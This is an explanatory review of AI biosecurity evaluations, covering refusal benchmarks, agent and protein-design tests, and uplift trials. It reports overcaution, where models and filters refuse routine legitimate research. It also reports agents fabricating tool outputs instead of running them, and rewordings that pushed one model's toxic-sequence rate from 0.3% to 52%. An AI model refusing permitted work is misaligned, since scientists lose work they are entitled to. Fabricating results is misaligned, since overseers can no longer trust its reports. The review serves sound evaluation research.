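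BioTIER covers a range of topics, but each test is a single message, and Marshall and colleagues did not test other languages, longer conversations or attempts to get around safeguards. The results therefore mostly show how models respond to direct requests. BioTIER also doesn't measure the quality of the answers, so a model that gives a wrong answer to a dangerous question gets the same mark as one that gives a useful answer. Several AI companies helped to pay for the project, although Marshall and colleagues say that funders had no role in the prompts, the analysis or the manuscript.

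A refusal rate is also hard to turn into an estimate of risk, because someone whom Claude refuses could use a more permissive model. The most permissive one, which anyone can download, answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts at least some of the time. Strict refusals still matter because downloadable models are generally less capable than the best closed ones, but they would matter less if that gap closed.

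### Refusing legitimate work

A system can refuse too much as well as too little. Over-refusal, or declining legitimate requests, counts against readiness because scientists cannot rely on a system that won't do their work. It is especially disruptive for agents, since a refusal at one step can stop the whole task.

On BioTIER, most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The strictest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, answered only 76.3% and 78.7%, mostly because they refused questions close to the boundary with riskier subjects. But greater caution does not always seem to lead to more refusals of harmless prompts. When Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing many more risky prompts in July, the share of harmless ones it answered barely changed.

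BioTIER's harmless prompts tend to be short and conceptual, unlike much laboratory work. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, gave agents tasks closer to real research. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks, each based on published work, and 46 fictional tasks that look like research but conceal a hazard. In one routine task, the agent has to design small proteins that bind to a snake toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. In the hidden-hazard tasks, the agent has to examine the accompanying data to find the hazard, because the wording does not reveal it.

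Wintermute and colleagues tested ten models, six of them with two kinds of agent software, for 16 configurations in all. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hidden-hazard tasks. Nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often than the hidden-hazard tasks, the reverse of what a developer would want.

Most of these refusals came from filters that blocked a request before the model processed it. For GPT-5.5, for example, filters blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%.

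Across the 16 configurations, the two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters reacted to the wording of the requests rather than the biology. This would explain why the routine tasks were refused more often, since they contain more words like "pathogen" that a filter might flag.

The correlation alone is weaker evidence for the surface-wording explanation than it looks, because it would also be high if some companies were stricter than others about everything in biology. The 16 configurations are also not independent. Eight use Anthropic models and four use OpenAI models, and models from the same company probably have similar filters. The better evidence for the explanation is that filters blocked many ordinary tasks while letting hidden hazards through.

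The test is also small. Each hidden-hazard task accounts for about two percentage points of the result, and each configuration attempted every task only three times. About 10% of the 5,136 runs produced no usable result.

Wintermute and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the outcome. They include staff of LatchBio, which ran the tests on its own platform, and Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who uses AI for bioengineering. LatchBio complains in *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that refusals disrupt legitimate work, and Boyle calls his daily experience with these models "one of frustration". People with this view chose both sets of tasks and have published only two of the 107, so outsiders can't easily check whether the routine tasks really are routine. Wintermute and colleagues do acknowledge that these tasks are not perfectly safe and that some developers may reasonably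 choose to refuse more of them than other developers do.

A model's measured refusal rate can depend heavily on which legitimate requests a test includes. GPT-5.5 answered about 98% or more of BioTIER's harmless prompts, but the model and its filters refused 44% of the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal. A student with general questions might never notice a problem, while a laboratory that studies toxins could find the same product almost useless. How many refusals of legitimate requests a developer should accept is partly a question of values and of who gets to decide.

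A refusal rate is also weak evidence of a system's judgment unless it covers both harmful and harmless requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design, arranged in groups of three. The prompts in each group involve the same kind of work on different targets, from an ordinary human protein to a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models.

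A model that refused everything would come first in a ranking by refusal rate. Weidener and colleagues therefore used Youden's J, the share of risky requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores 0 (1 − 1), as does one that refuses nothing (0 − 0). A model that refuses every risky request and no harmless ones scores 1.

Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions. It was no better at catching the risky prompts, and it apparently refused more of the harmless ones.

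A high J shows that a model treats dangerous targets differently, but it doesn't show that the model is right to refuse the work, because even the riskiest RefusalBench prompts could come from legitimate researchers. For example, someone might want a protein that binds to a toxin in order to block it. Weidener and colleagues work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and present RefusalBench as a guide for people choosing a model for research.

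### Could better reasoning make a model safer?

These results make scientific ability and safety look separate. The best argument against this is that a model has to understand biology to recognize a biological hazard. A filter that checks for suspicious words will miss a danger that is in the data rather than the wording, but a system that reasons like a good biologist might catch it. On this view, a reasoning benchmark measures an ability that safety depends on.

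BioSecBench-Refusal provides some evidence for this. In a second version of the test, Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to judge whether they should accept each task, instead of carrying it out, and to choose the reason for any concern from a fixed list. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5–19.6% of the hidden-hazard tasks in this version, compared with 13% when they were asked to do the work. Wintermute and colleagues call these estimates preliminary, because filters blocked so many requests that the models made few decisions of their own.

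The improvement is small and would mean catching about one to three more hazards over 46 tasks. The agents also had a hint in their instructions that a task might raise a biosecurity concern. An attacker wouldn't include that hint, although a developer could tell its model to check every request.

Extra suspicion may also increase over-refusal. When judging the routine tasks in one configuration, GPT-5.5 rejected 20% of them, compared with 4% when asked to do the work. If these figures are comparable, the hint led to about ten more mistaken refusals among the 61 routine tasks, several times the number of extra hazards caught.

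The reply is still partly right, because a model that can't interpret a protein structure is unlikely to notice that the protein is dangerous. Better reasoning could therefore make better safeguards possible. But a high score on LifeSciBench doesn't show that a model will look for danger without a reminder, or that it will stop if it finds any. Even with the hint, GPT-5.5 and Grok caught fewer than one in five of the hidden hazards by their own judgment.

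Newer models have not consistently refused more often, either. On BioTIER, Google's Gemini 3 models and OpenAI's GPT-5 models generally refused far more of the risky prompts than the Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 models before them, but GPT-5.5 refused fewer than GPT-5.4. These changes may reflect each company's policies more than its models' capabilities.

### GPT-5.5 with its filters off

Before GPT-5.5 was released, SecureBio assessed both what the model knew and what it would refuse. The model outscored every expert on the Virology Capabilities Test and refused none of the questions. OpenAI had switched off its biology filters for the assessment, which let SecureBio measure the model's knowledge but made the refusal results hard to interpret.

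On BioTIER, the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5 was tested without filters, while GPT-5.4 still had its filters on, so SecureBio could not conclude that GPT-5.5 would be less safe once released.

Three SecureBio experts also spent about 22 hours in total talking to the pre-release models. The models usually recognized high-risk requests and gave brief, general advice instead of practical details. SecureBio thought this would probably limit how much the models could help novices. It was more worried about experienced people, who might need help only with choosing a research direction or identifying the main obstacles.

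Some of the refusals still contained useful information, because the safer alternative the model offered answered part of the original question. ABLE tests whether agents can use protein design tools. In one of its tasks, the model stated a refusal in every run, which would have been a perfect result on a test that checked only for refusals, but its answers still earned points.

Weidener and colleagues also found that nine of 18 leading models expressed reservations but partly helped anyway on the riskiest RefusalBench prompts. BioTIER's graders try to address this by checking whether a response contains what the user asked for, regardless of any warnings. This rule is better, but it still treats partial and complete answers the same.

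Filters on the released version of GPT-5.5 might have blocked some of the answers that SecureBio saw, but SecureBio could not check this during the assessment. It also says that it did not systematically test whether users could get around the model's safeguards, so it was uncertain whether the safeguards would withstand a highly motivated person. Its results are good evidence of how much GPT-5.5 knows about virology, but they do not show that an attacker would fail to get that knowledge from the model.

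## Tests of agents and biological design models

Question benchmarks test written answers, which a grader can compare with a list of points. Agents and design models may instead produce a DNA sequence, a protein or a program for a laboratory robot. Reading these outputs reveals very little about whether they would do good or harm when somebody makes or runs them. A specialist can explain what is wrong with a paragraph about an Alzheimer's drug, but can't read a string of 300 amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and tell whether the protein would fold. Language models are also bad at judging sequences. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) had five models judge sequences that specialised software had flagged as probable toxins, and the best model recognised only 17.5% of them.

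Evaluators therefore check the output itself. The easiest check is whether a program runs in a simulator or a design meets its specification. Prediction software can also estimate whether a protein would fold and what it would do. The strongest check is to make the design in a wet lab, but evaluators rarely do this, partly because testing a dangerous design means creating it.

*AI for Biologists* (2026) describes several ways to connect a language-model agent to a design model. The agent can call the design model as a tool, or developers can use the design model to score the agent's answers during training. In the second case, the agent learns the design model's mistakes, and evaluators who graded the agent with the same design model would probably miss them.

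### ABC-Bench

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents on three tasks. In the first, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join into a longer sequence. In the second, it writes a program for a robot to join the pieces. The third, a security task, measures whether an agent could help someone get a dangerous order past DNA sellers' checks. Anthropic and OpenAI have used these tasks in their risk assessments.

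For comparison, the team hired biologists who had a doctorate or similar experience, and who had done at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology and at least two years of Python programming. They were paid $200 per task, had up to five hours for each and could not use AI. They worked 175 hours in total. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

| Task | Experts' mean score | Models' mean scores | Models that refused over 90% of the time |
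|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 0.33 (12 experts) | 0.70 to 1.00 | None |
| Programming the robot | 0.20 (9 experts) | 0.51 to 1.00 | None |
| Security task | 0.22 (13 experts) | 0.39 to 0.78 | Four of eight |

The models did best where published methods exist, and worst on the security task, where they had to invent their own. Still, the team reports that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks. The scores leave out refusals, so this claim covers only the answers that models gave. On the security task, it covers four models. Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score for designing DNA, but it refused more than half of the attempts.

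The median expert was also easy to beat. On the DNA design task, the published mean, standard error and percentiles are consistent with seven of the twelve experts scoring zero, four scoring 0.75 and one getting full marks. If those were the scores, a model only had to score above zero to beat the median, and five experts outscored both Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The test required experts to write code, which may be why so many of them failed. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues point out that a biologist would normally use a dedicated DNA design program for this work, and they found coding errors in several submissions. The comparison is good evidence that agents can do these tasks, but it doesn't show that they understand the biology better than the experts do. The robot task result is more impressive, since six of the eight models outperformed all nine experts, but that task also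 partly tests programming.

The team then tried the robot task in a real laboratory, using an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high. A person gave the model the instructions for a commercial DNA assembly kit, photographs of the robot's work surface and the locations of the materials. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the program. If the program failed to compile, the person pasted in the error message and asked for a correction, but changed nothing else. The team confirmed by sequencing that all three experiments produced the intended DNA.

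Three successful experiments are much stronger evidence than a simulator score, but they are a very small sample. If the true success rate were only 37%, three successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The work was also routine, and a person had set up the robot.

The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulator. The team thinks this is because the model didn't always check its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory the person kept returning errors until the program compiled. A score for an agent working alone may therefore understate what a person and an agent can do together, even if the person does little more than copy and paste.

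### Can agents use the design tools?

Design models usually require some expertise to operate. If a chat model could operate them for anyone who asked, many more people could use them, including people who shouldn't.

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) divides a protein design project into a planning task and eight steps, including finding the protein's structure, choosing a design tool, running it and picking the best results. The evaluation measures whether agents could help someone make a virus more dangerous, so the researchers withhold the name of the virus, the properties involved and the scoring details.

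Seven of the 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, refused everything. Of the rest, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did best. Both got full marks in all ten attempts at four of the eight steps, mostly those that involved finding information and choosing tools. They were much worse at working out a design strategy. Gemini was the only model to get full marks at least once on every step.

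Cai and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of completing the whole project by multiplying the success rates for the steps. For Gemini, that is:

1 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 ≈ 2.7%

This low figure describes an agent that gets one attempt at each step and no help. If a person instead lets it try each step ten times and can recognise a correct result, a step that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰), and the chance of completing all eight steps rises to about 94%. Both figures assume that attempts are independent, and the second also assumes that the user has the expertise to tell a good result from a bad one. The risk from the same agent therefore depends heavily on who is using it.

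Both estimates could be too high for another reason. The team had already installed the tools, and gave the agent the correct answers from earlier steps where it needed them. An agent working from start to finish would have to install the tools itself and deal with its own earlier mistakes.

A low score can also have causes other than a lack of biological skill. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.29 on the step that involved running a design tool, but 0.97 excluding the runs in which it stopped early. Several other models invented the output of tools instead of running them. Better software around the model might fix such faults without adding any knowledge of biology, so the original score is a poor guide to what the model could do after an update.

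Eleven experts tried three of the ABLE tasks without AI. They averaged 0.86 at running the design tool, matching the best models. On planning they averaged 0.55, compared with 0.88 for both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, although the experts had only an hour. Models also did better at choosing among finished designs. An agent might therefore help most with the work before and after running the tool.

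For *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), RAND tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It first gave them 61 questions about which tool suits a task, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. Six of the seven scored above 80% on the multiple-choice questions that only described a function, such as designing a protein. On questions that described a risky project, many scores fell to between 30% and 70%. Refusals and blocks by filters explain some of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The two sets contained different questions, so the ones about risky projects may have been harder.

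The RAND team then had agents operate two tools, with ten attempts for each combination of model, protein and prompt. One tool predicts which mutations help a virus escape the immune system, and the other, ESM3, designs proteins. Most agents that accepted the work could do it, but not every time. They often took a sensible approach but failed because of a single mistake, such as submitting a protein of the wrong length. Grok 4.3 often gave up on ESM3 because it wrongly assumed that its computer was too slow. Lee and colleagues think that a person watching could have corrected many of these errors, even without knowing the tools.

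GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were harder to assess because the models refused, or their filters blocked, most of the work on viral proteins. RAND's results therefore provide little information about how well these models could do that work.

More detailed instructions did not reliably improve the agents' performance. On one ESM3 task, agents did worse as the prompts gave them more biological information. An evaluator who tries only one prompt could therefore overestimate or underestimate a model's ability.

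Neither ABLE nor the RAND study shows that a design works. One of RAND's tasks was to redesign green fluorescent protein, a harmless jellyfish protein that glows. Some agents produced versions whose predicted structures closely resembled the original, although only 37–55% of the amino acids matched. But RAND didn't make any of these proteins, so nobody knows if they glow. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a glowing protein designed with ESM3 that shares only 58% of its sequence with its closest known relative. So ESM3 can produce working proteins, but an agent's first attempt with it may not work.

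### Refusals and toxic proteins

SPIKE-Bench, a benchmark by Quan and colleagues, tests general language models on writing protein sequences without a design tool. It has 631 requests for toxin-like proteins, based on entries in a public database. The team sent each request once to 32 models. A response counts as a functional risk only if the model complies, the sequence looks like a plausible protein, and software predicts that it is toxic. The share of responses that met all three conditions ranged from 0% to 50.7%, with a median of 11.4%.

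A model's refusal rate was almost useless for predicting its risk score, with a correlation of −0.05 between the two. GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, but their risk scores were nearly identical, at 24.1% and 24.4%, because GPT-5.2 produced a flagged sequence for about 42% of the requests it accepted. One small model, Ministral-3-8B, also refused nothing but scored 0.0% because it hardly ever wrote a usable sequence.

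However, the five models that refused more than 90% of the requests all had risk scores of 1.1% or less, partly because a model that refuses 98.3% of requests can't score above 1.7%. For the other 27 models, the score depended mostly on how well they wrote proteins. Even a very high refusal rate offers limited reassurance. GPT-5 refused 97.5% of the original requests and scored 0.3%, but when the team reworded a sample of 50 requests, its score rose to 52%.

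The risk score is only a prediction. The toxicity software measures how much of each amino acid a protein contains, but not their order, so it would give a real toxin and a scrambled copy the same result. The plausibility checks have to reject the scrambled copy. In a test on known proteins, the software correctly flagged 93.2% of the toxins and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the harmless proteins. Another program flagged only 33.6% of the same toxins. Replacing the first program with the second hardly changed the ranking of ten models but lowered their scores. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages, and a score of 50.7% doesn't mean that half of the responses were working toxins. Quan and colleagues deliberately did not make any of the proteins.

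They also built a filter that cut the risk score to 0.5% or less for all 32 models while blocking only 1% of a set of harmless requests. It was less reliable against requests with a disguised purpose. A filter like this runs separately from the model, so people who download a model can leave the filter out.

### What Evo 2 and the bacteriophages show

Developers who plan to publish a model's weights sometimes leave dangerous material out of its training data. Evo 2, a design model that generates DNA, is the best-known example. Its developers trained it on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life but excluded viruses known to infect humans, according to Chan and colleagues.

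Excluding data on some viruses from training has an advantage over refusal training, because an attacker can't get a model to reveal something it never learned. But a list of excluded data only describes what the model was trained on, and the model may still be able to infer some of the rest from related organisms. Evaluators would have to test it on the excluded viruses to see whether it can. If it did badly, they could conclude that the exclusion had worked for the model as released.

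Researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They started from a small, well-known bacteriophage, made some of the AI-designed versions in the laboratory, and found 16 viable ones that differed substantially from known bacteriophages. This laboratory test established that AI models can generate whole genomes that work, which no score from prediction software could have done.

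This result is much weaker evidence about viruses that infect people, because the researchers had a small genome and a natural template to work from. Chan and colleagues cite later work in which Evo 2's viable bacteriophages stayed close to known sequences, and other studies in which the DNA it generated lacked important features of natural genomes. They also found no published case of anyone using AI to design a new human pathogen and confirming in a laboratory that it worked. To assess whether AI could do this, evaluators have to test it on harmless stand-ins, such as bacteriophages and glowing proteins, and judge how far the results carry over to human pathogens.

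Lee and colleagues note that the bacteriophage researchers used versions of the models that had been trained further. A test of Evo 2 as released would therefore have measured a different model from the one that generated the working genomes.

### After the weights are public

The same problem applies to any model with public weights. Let w₀ be the weights that a developer publishes, and c(w) the dangerous ability of a model with weights w. A test at release measures c(w₀). But people who download the model can train it further, so the relevant quantity is:

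C = the largest c(w) for any weights w that users can reach from w₀

Users can leave the model unchanged, so C is at least c(w₀). Even a perfect test at release therefore gives only a lower limit on what the model could do later. A company that keeps the weights private can repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, but if it publishes them, other people can change the model without the company knowing.

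Evo 2 was originally trained without data from viruses that infect humans. Chan and colleagues report that researchers with access to the model's weights later trained it on data from 110 of these viruses, after which it had a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Many other tools are just as open. In a survey that Chan and colleagues cite, 61.5% of the tools classified as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

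The main reply is that C may not be much larger than c(w₀) in practice. Further training can add only what someone has data for, and the people doing it must know how to choose the data, run the training and recognise a useful result. In the Evo 2 study, data from 110 viruses brought only a modest improvement, which fits this view. Identifying a dangerous variant is also much easier than designing one that works, and Chan and colleagues consider practical laboratory skill a substantial further barrier.

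This argument is reasonable for Evo 2 today, but the evidence for it is limited to what one team achieved in one study. A team with more money or better data might achieve more. The need for skill may also decline. RAND's agents could already work out how to run unfamiliar tools, although none of the tests above required an agent to retrain a design model. A developer who relies on this argument has to predict what data and skills other people will have for as long as copies of the model exist.

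## Trials that measure what people achieve with AI help

Benchmarks and agent tests mostly leave out the person using the model. A novice may not know what to ask, may believe a wrong answer, or may understand a procedure and still contaminate the sample. An uplift trial includes these problems. Researchers give one group of people an AI system and a similar group the usual alternative, then compare what the groups achieve.

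### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit the kind of people they want to learn about, such as novices with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assign each person to one of two groups, so the groups differ only by chance in talent, education and patience. One group can use AI models as well as the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Before the trial starts, the researchers state which outcome they will count, such as the share of people who finish a set of tasks. This keeps them from measuring many outcomes and reporting only the one that looks best.

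Let p₁ be the share of the AI group that succeeds and p₀ the share of the internet group. Researchers usually compare them in one of these ways:

Difference = p₁ − p₀

Risk ratio = p₁ / p₀

Odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

If AI raised the success rate from 50% to 80%, the difference would be 30 percentage points, the risk ratio 1.6 and the odds ratio 4. These all describe the same improvement, so a headline figure is hard to interpret unless readers know which measure it is.

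A trial addresses whether an AI system is ready for use more directly than a benchmark score does, because it measures uplift, which is what the AI adds to what people could already do. Uplift can be negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

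A trial's comparison group determines what the trial can show. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial that Reflection, an AI company, ran before releasing its Beam model. The trial compared novices using Beam with novices using Kimi K3, which was already available. This is a sensible way to test whether releasing Beam would make things worse, but it can't show how much more either model helps than a search engine does. The results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

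Trials about misuse involve ordinary volunteers and harmless material. Some also run with the model's filters off, so their results may not apply to the released product.

### Novices at a computer

Two larger trials came out in February 2026, and their results seem to conflict. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices tasks from eight benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and ABC-Bench. The AI group could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 90 minutes for most questions, five hours for an ABC-Bench task and 13 hours for a long virology exercise.

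| Task | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Designing DNA pieces (ABC-Bench) | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology exercise | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The novices with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was the long virology exercise, for which both groups received the scientific paper that described the method. Zhang and colleagues think this made the exercise a matter of reading the right source rather than finding it. If they are right, part of the AI's advantage on the other benchmarks may have come from finding information, and the advantage would shrink for someone who already had the key paper.

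Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate overall (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, which is roughly three and a half times as high but still means that more than four out of five answers were wrong.

Only the trial's 47 participants with technical backgrounds, who did the coding tasks and the virology exercise, were randomly assigned to groups. The results on the other six benchmarks come from ten people, most with backgrounds in the arts or social sciences, who alternated between working with AI and without it. Alternating lets each person serve as their own comparison, but ten people are a small sample for claims about novices in general.

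On the Virology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90, so some of that advantage may be due to the extra time. The two groups of novices had the same time limits, so this doesn't affect the comparison between them.

Novices with AI usually did worse than the models did alone. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, they scored 25.3% and the models scored 49.2%. Novices might therefore have done better by copying the models' answers, and Zhang and colleagues did find that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Novices improved on the models most clearly on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, but a few participants had found some of its questions online and the researchers stopped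 collecting data for it early.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. They inferred this from participants' answers and notes, where someone might not mention a refusal that delayed them by five minutes. About a quarter of the participants with AI did mention at least one refusal. The result suggests that the safeguards rarely stopped anyone, but it doesn't measure how often they got in the way.

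### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the other trial, which took place in a wet lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet with AI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They could try each task as often as they liked, but nobody taught them any techniques or told them which materials to use.

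The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the safety filters off. GPT-5 became available to them in August. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned the groups. The internet group could read forums but not post on them, and software blocked AI answers in search results. The people who marked the samples did not know which group had produced them.

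The tasks used a harmless virus and unconnected materials to model parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was the share of people who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
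|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

(Apart from the figures for growing cells and for the core tasks, the success rates are worked out from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.)

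The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days earlier. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in growing cells was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). This result is weaker evidence than it appears because it excludes people who dropped out, and because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the chance that one would be significant by luck.

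People with AI also got further in the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group succeeded. These results aren't independent, because the same people appear at each step, but they are some evidence that AI helped. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes the pattern as a positive trend.

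### What the laboratory result rules out

"No significant difference" is a narrower result than "AI does not help", though newspapers and policymakers could easily read it that way. If two more people in the AI group had completed the core tasks, that group would have been ahead.

A 95% interval is the range of effects compatible with the data. For the core tasks, the intervals were 0.24 to 2.62 for the risk ratio and −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points for the difference. The next table compares several possible effects with these intervals.

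| Possible effect of AI | Risk ratio | Difference | Compatible with the ratio interval? | Compatible with the difference interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves success, from 6.6% to 3.3% | 0.5 | −3.3 points | Yes | Yes |
| Doubles success, from 6.6% to 13.2% | 2.0 | +6.6 points | Yes | Yes |
| Forecasters' prediction, from 12% to 27% | 2.25 | +15 points | Yes | No |
| Researchers' planning assumption, from 18.8% to 40.4% | 2.1 | +21.6 points | Yes | No |
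| Same odds ratio as Zhang and colleagues found, from 6.6% to 22.7% | 3.4 | +16 points | No | No |
| Fivefold, from 6.6% to 33% | 5.0 | +26 points | No | No |

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models on novices like these, but its results are consistent with a doubling, no effect, or even some harm. They do rule out the percentage-point gain the researchers had planned for, mainly because so few people in either group succeeded.

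The low success rates also reduced the trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 90% power. With the success rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The upper limit happens to match the one for the core tasks, but this interval is for a single new task. The estimate is a reasonable best guess, but the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had succeeded, and it assumes that results on one task help predict results on the others.

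The 4.16 for computer work is an odds ratio and the 1.42 for laboratory work is a risk ratio, so together they don't show that AI helps three times as much at a computer as in a laboratory. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise the success rate for growing cells from 55% to about 84%, a risk ratio of only 1.5. Chan and colleagues compared the two trials and concluded that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The results for the core tasks support this conclusion, since the interval for those tasks excludes an effect as large as the one at the computer. But the intervals of the two trials overlap, and the true gap could be much smaller than the gap between the headline figures.

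### Smaller trials, and trials with experts

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a United States government research centre, ran an earlier wet-lab trial with ten of its employees who had no laboratory experience (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). They tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would still occur by chance about 26% of the time.

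After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues report three of five for the internet group, but they also write that one person succeeded on the first attempt and one more on the second, which makes two. The researchers helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

The pilot is more useful for its observations. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The version used in the trial did not have this problem, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. A written test would probably not reveal either fault.

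Anthropic has also run several trials, most of them about written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies, lists a trial with 30 experts that found no significant benefit from Claude 3. In a later trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, and people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Zhang and colleagues note that such results contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply its ASL-3 protections to Opus 4, but that these trials had only about eight to ten participants. Anthropic also ran a wet-lab trial with eight people in 2025 and found no evidence of uplift, but a trial that small could have detected only a very large effect.

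Novices may be the wrong people to study if the main concern is someone with training who lacks one piece of knowledge. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans that scored 0.64 on average with AI help and 0.37 with only the internet. Anthropic reports that the difference was significant but that no plan was fully workable. If these figures are right, they are some of the best evidence that AI helps experts and not just beginners. However, the trial tested only written plans, and a better plan may not lead to a successful experiment.

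Britain's AISI reported in December 2025 that leading models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. This finding concerns what models can write, so it belongs with the benchmark results. AISI has also done hands-on laboratory work, but Hong and colleagues describe that work, like the Los Alamos and Anthropic trials, as very small, short or both.

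### Why high scores did not carry over to the laboratory

In the Boston-area trial, novices who used AI models for eight weeks completed the core tasks no more often than novices who did not. Before the trial, o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a commentary by one of the trial's senior authors, published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. Hong and colleagues had picked the three companies' models for their scores on such tests.

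One explanation is that benchmark scores overstate how much AI helps in practice. Experts write the questions in precise technical language and include the relevant details, while a novice may ask why the cells "look weird" and leave out the detail that matters. Novices also struggle to tell good answers from bad ones, and text cannot give them manual skill. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over time, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

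Others think the trial understates what AI can do because the models were old, the time was short and the participants used the models badly. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

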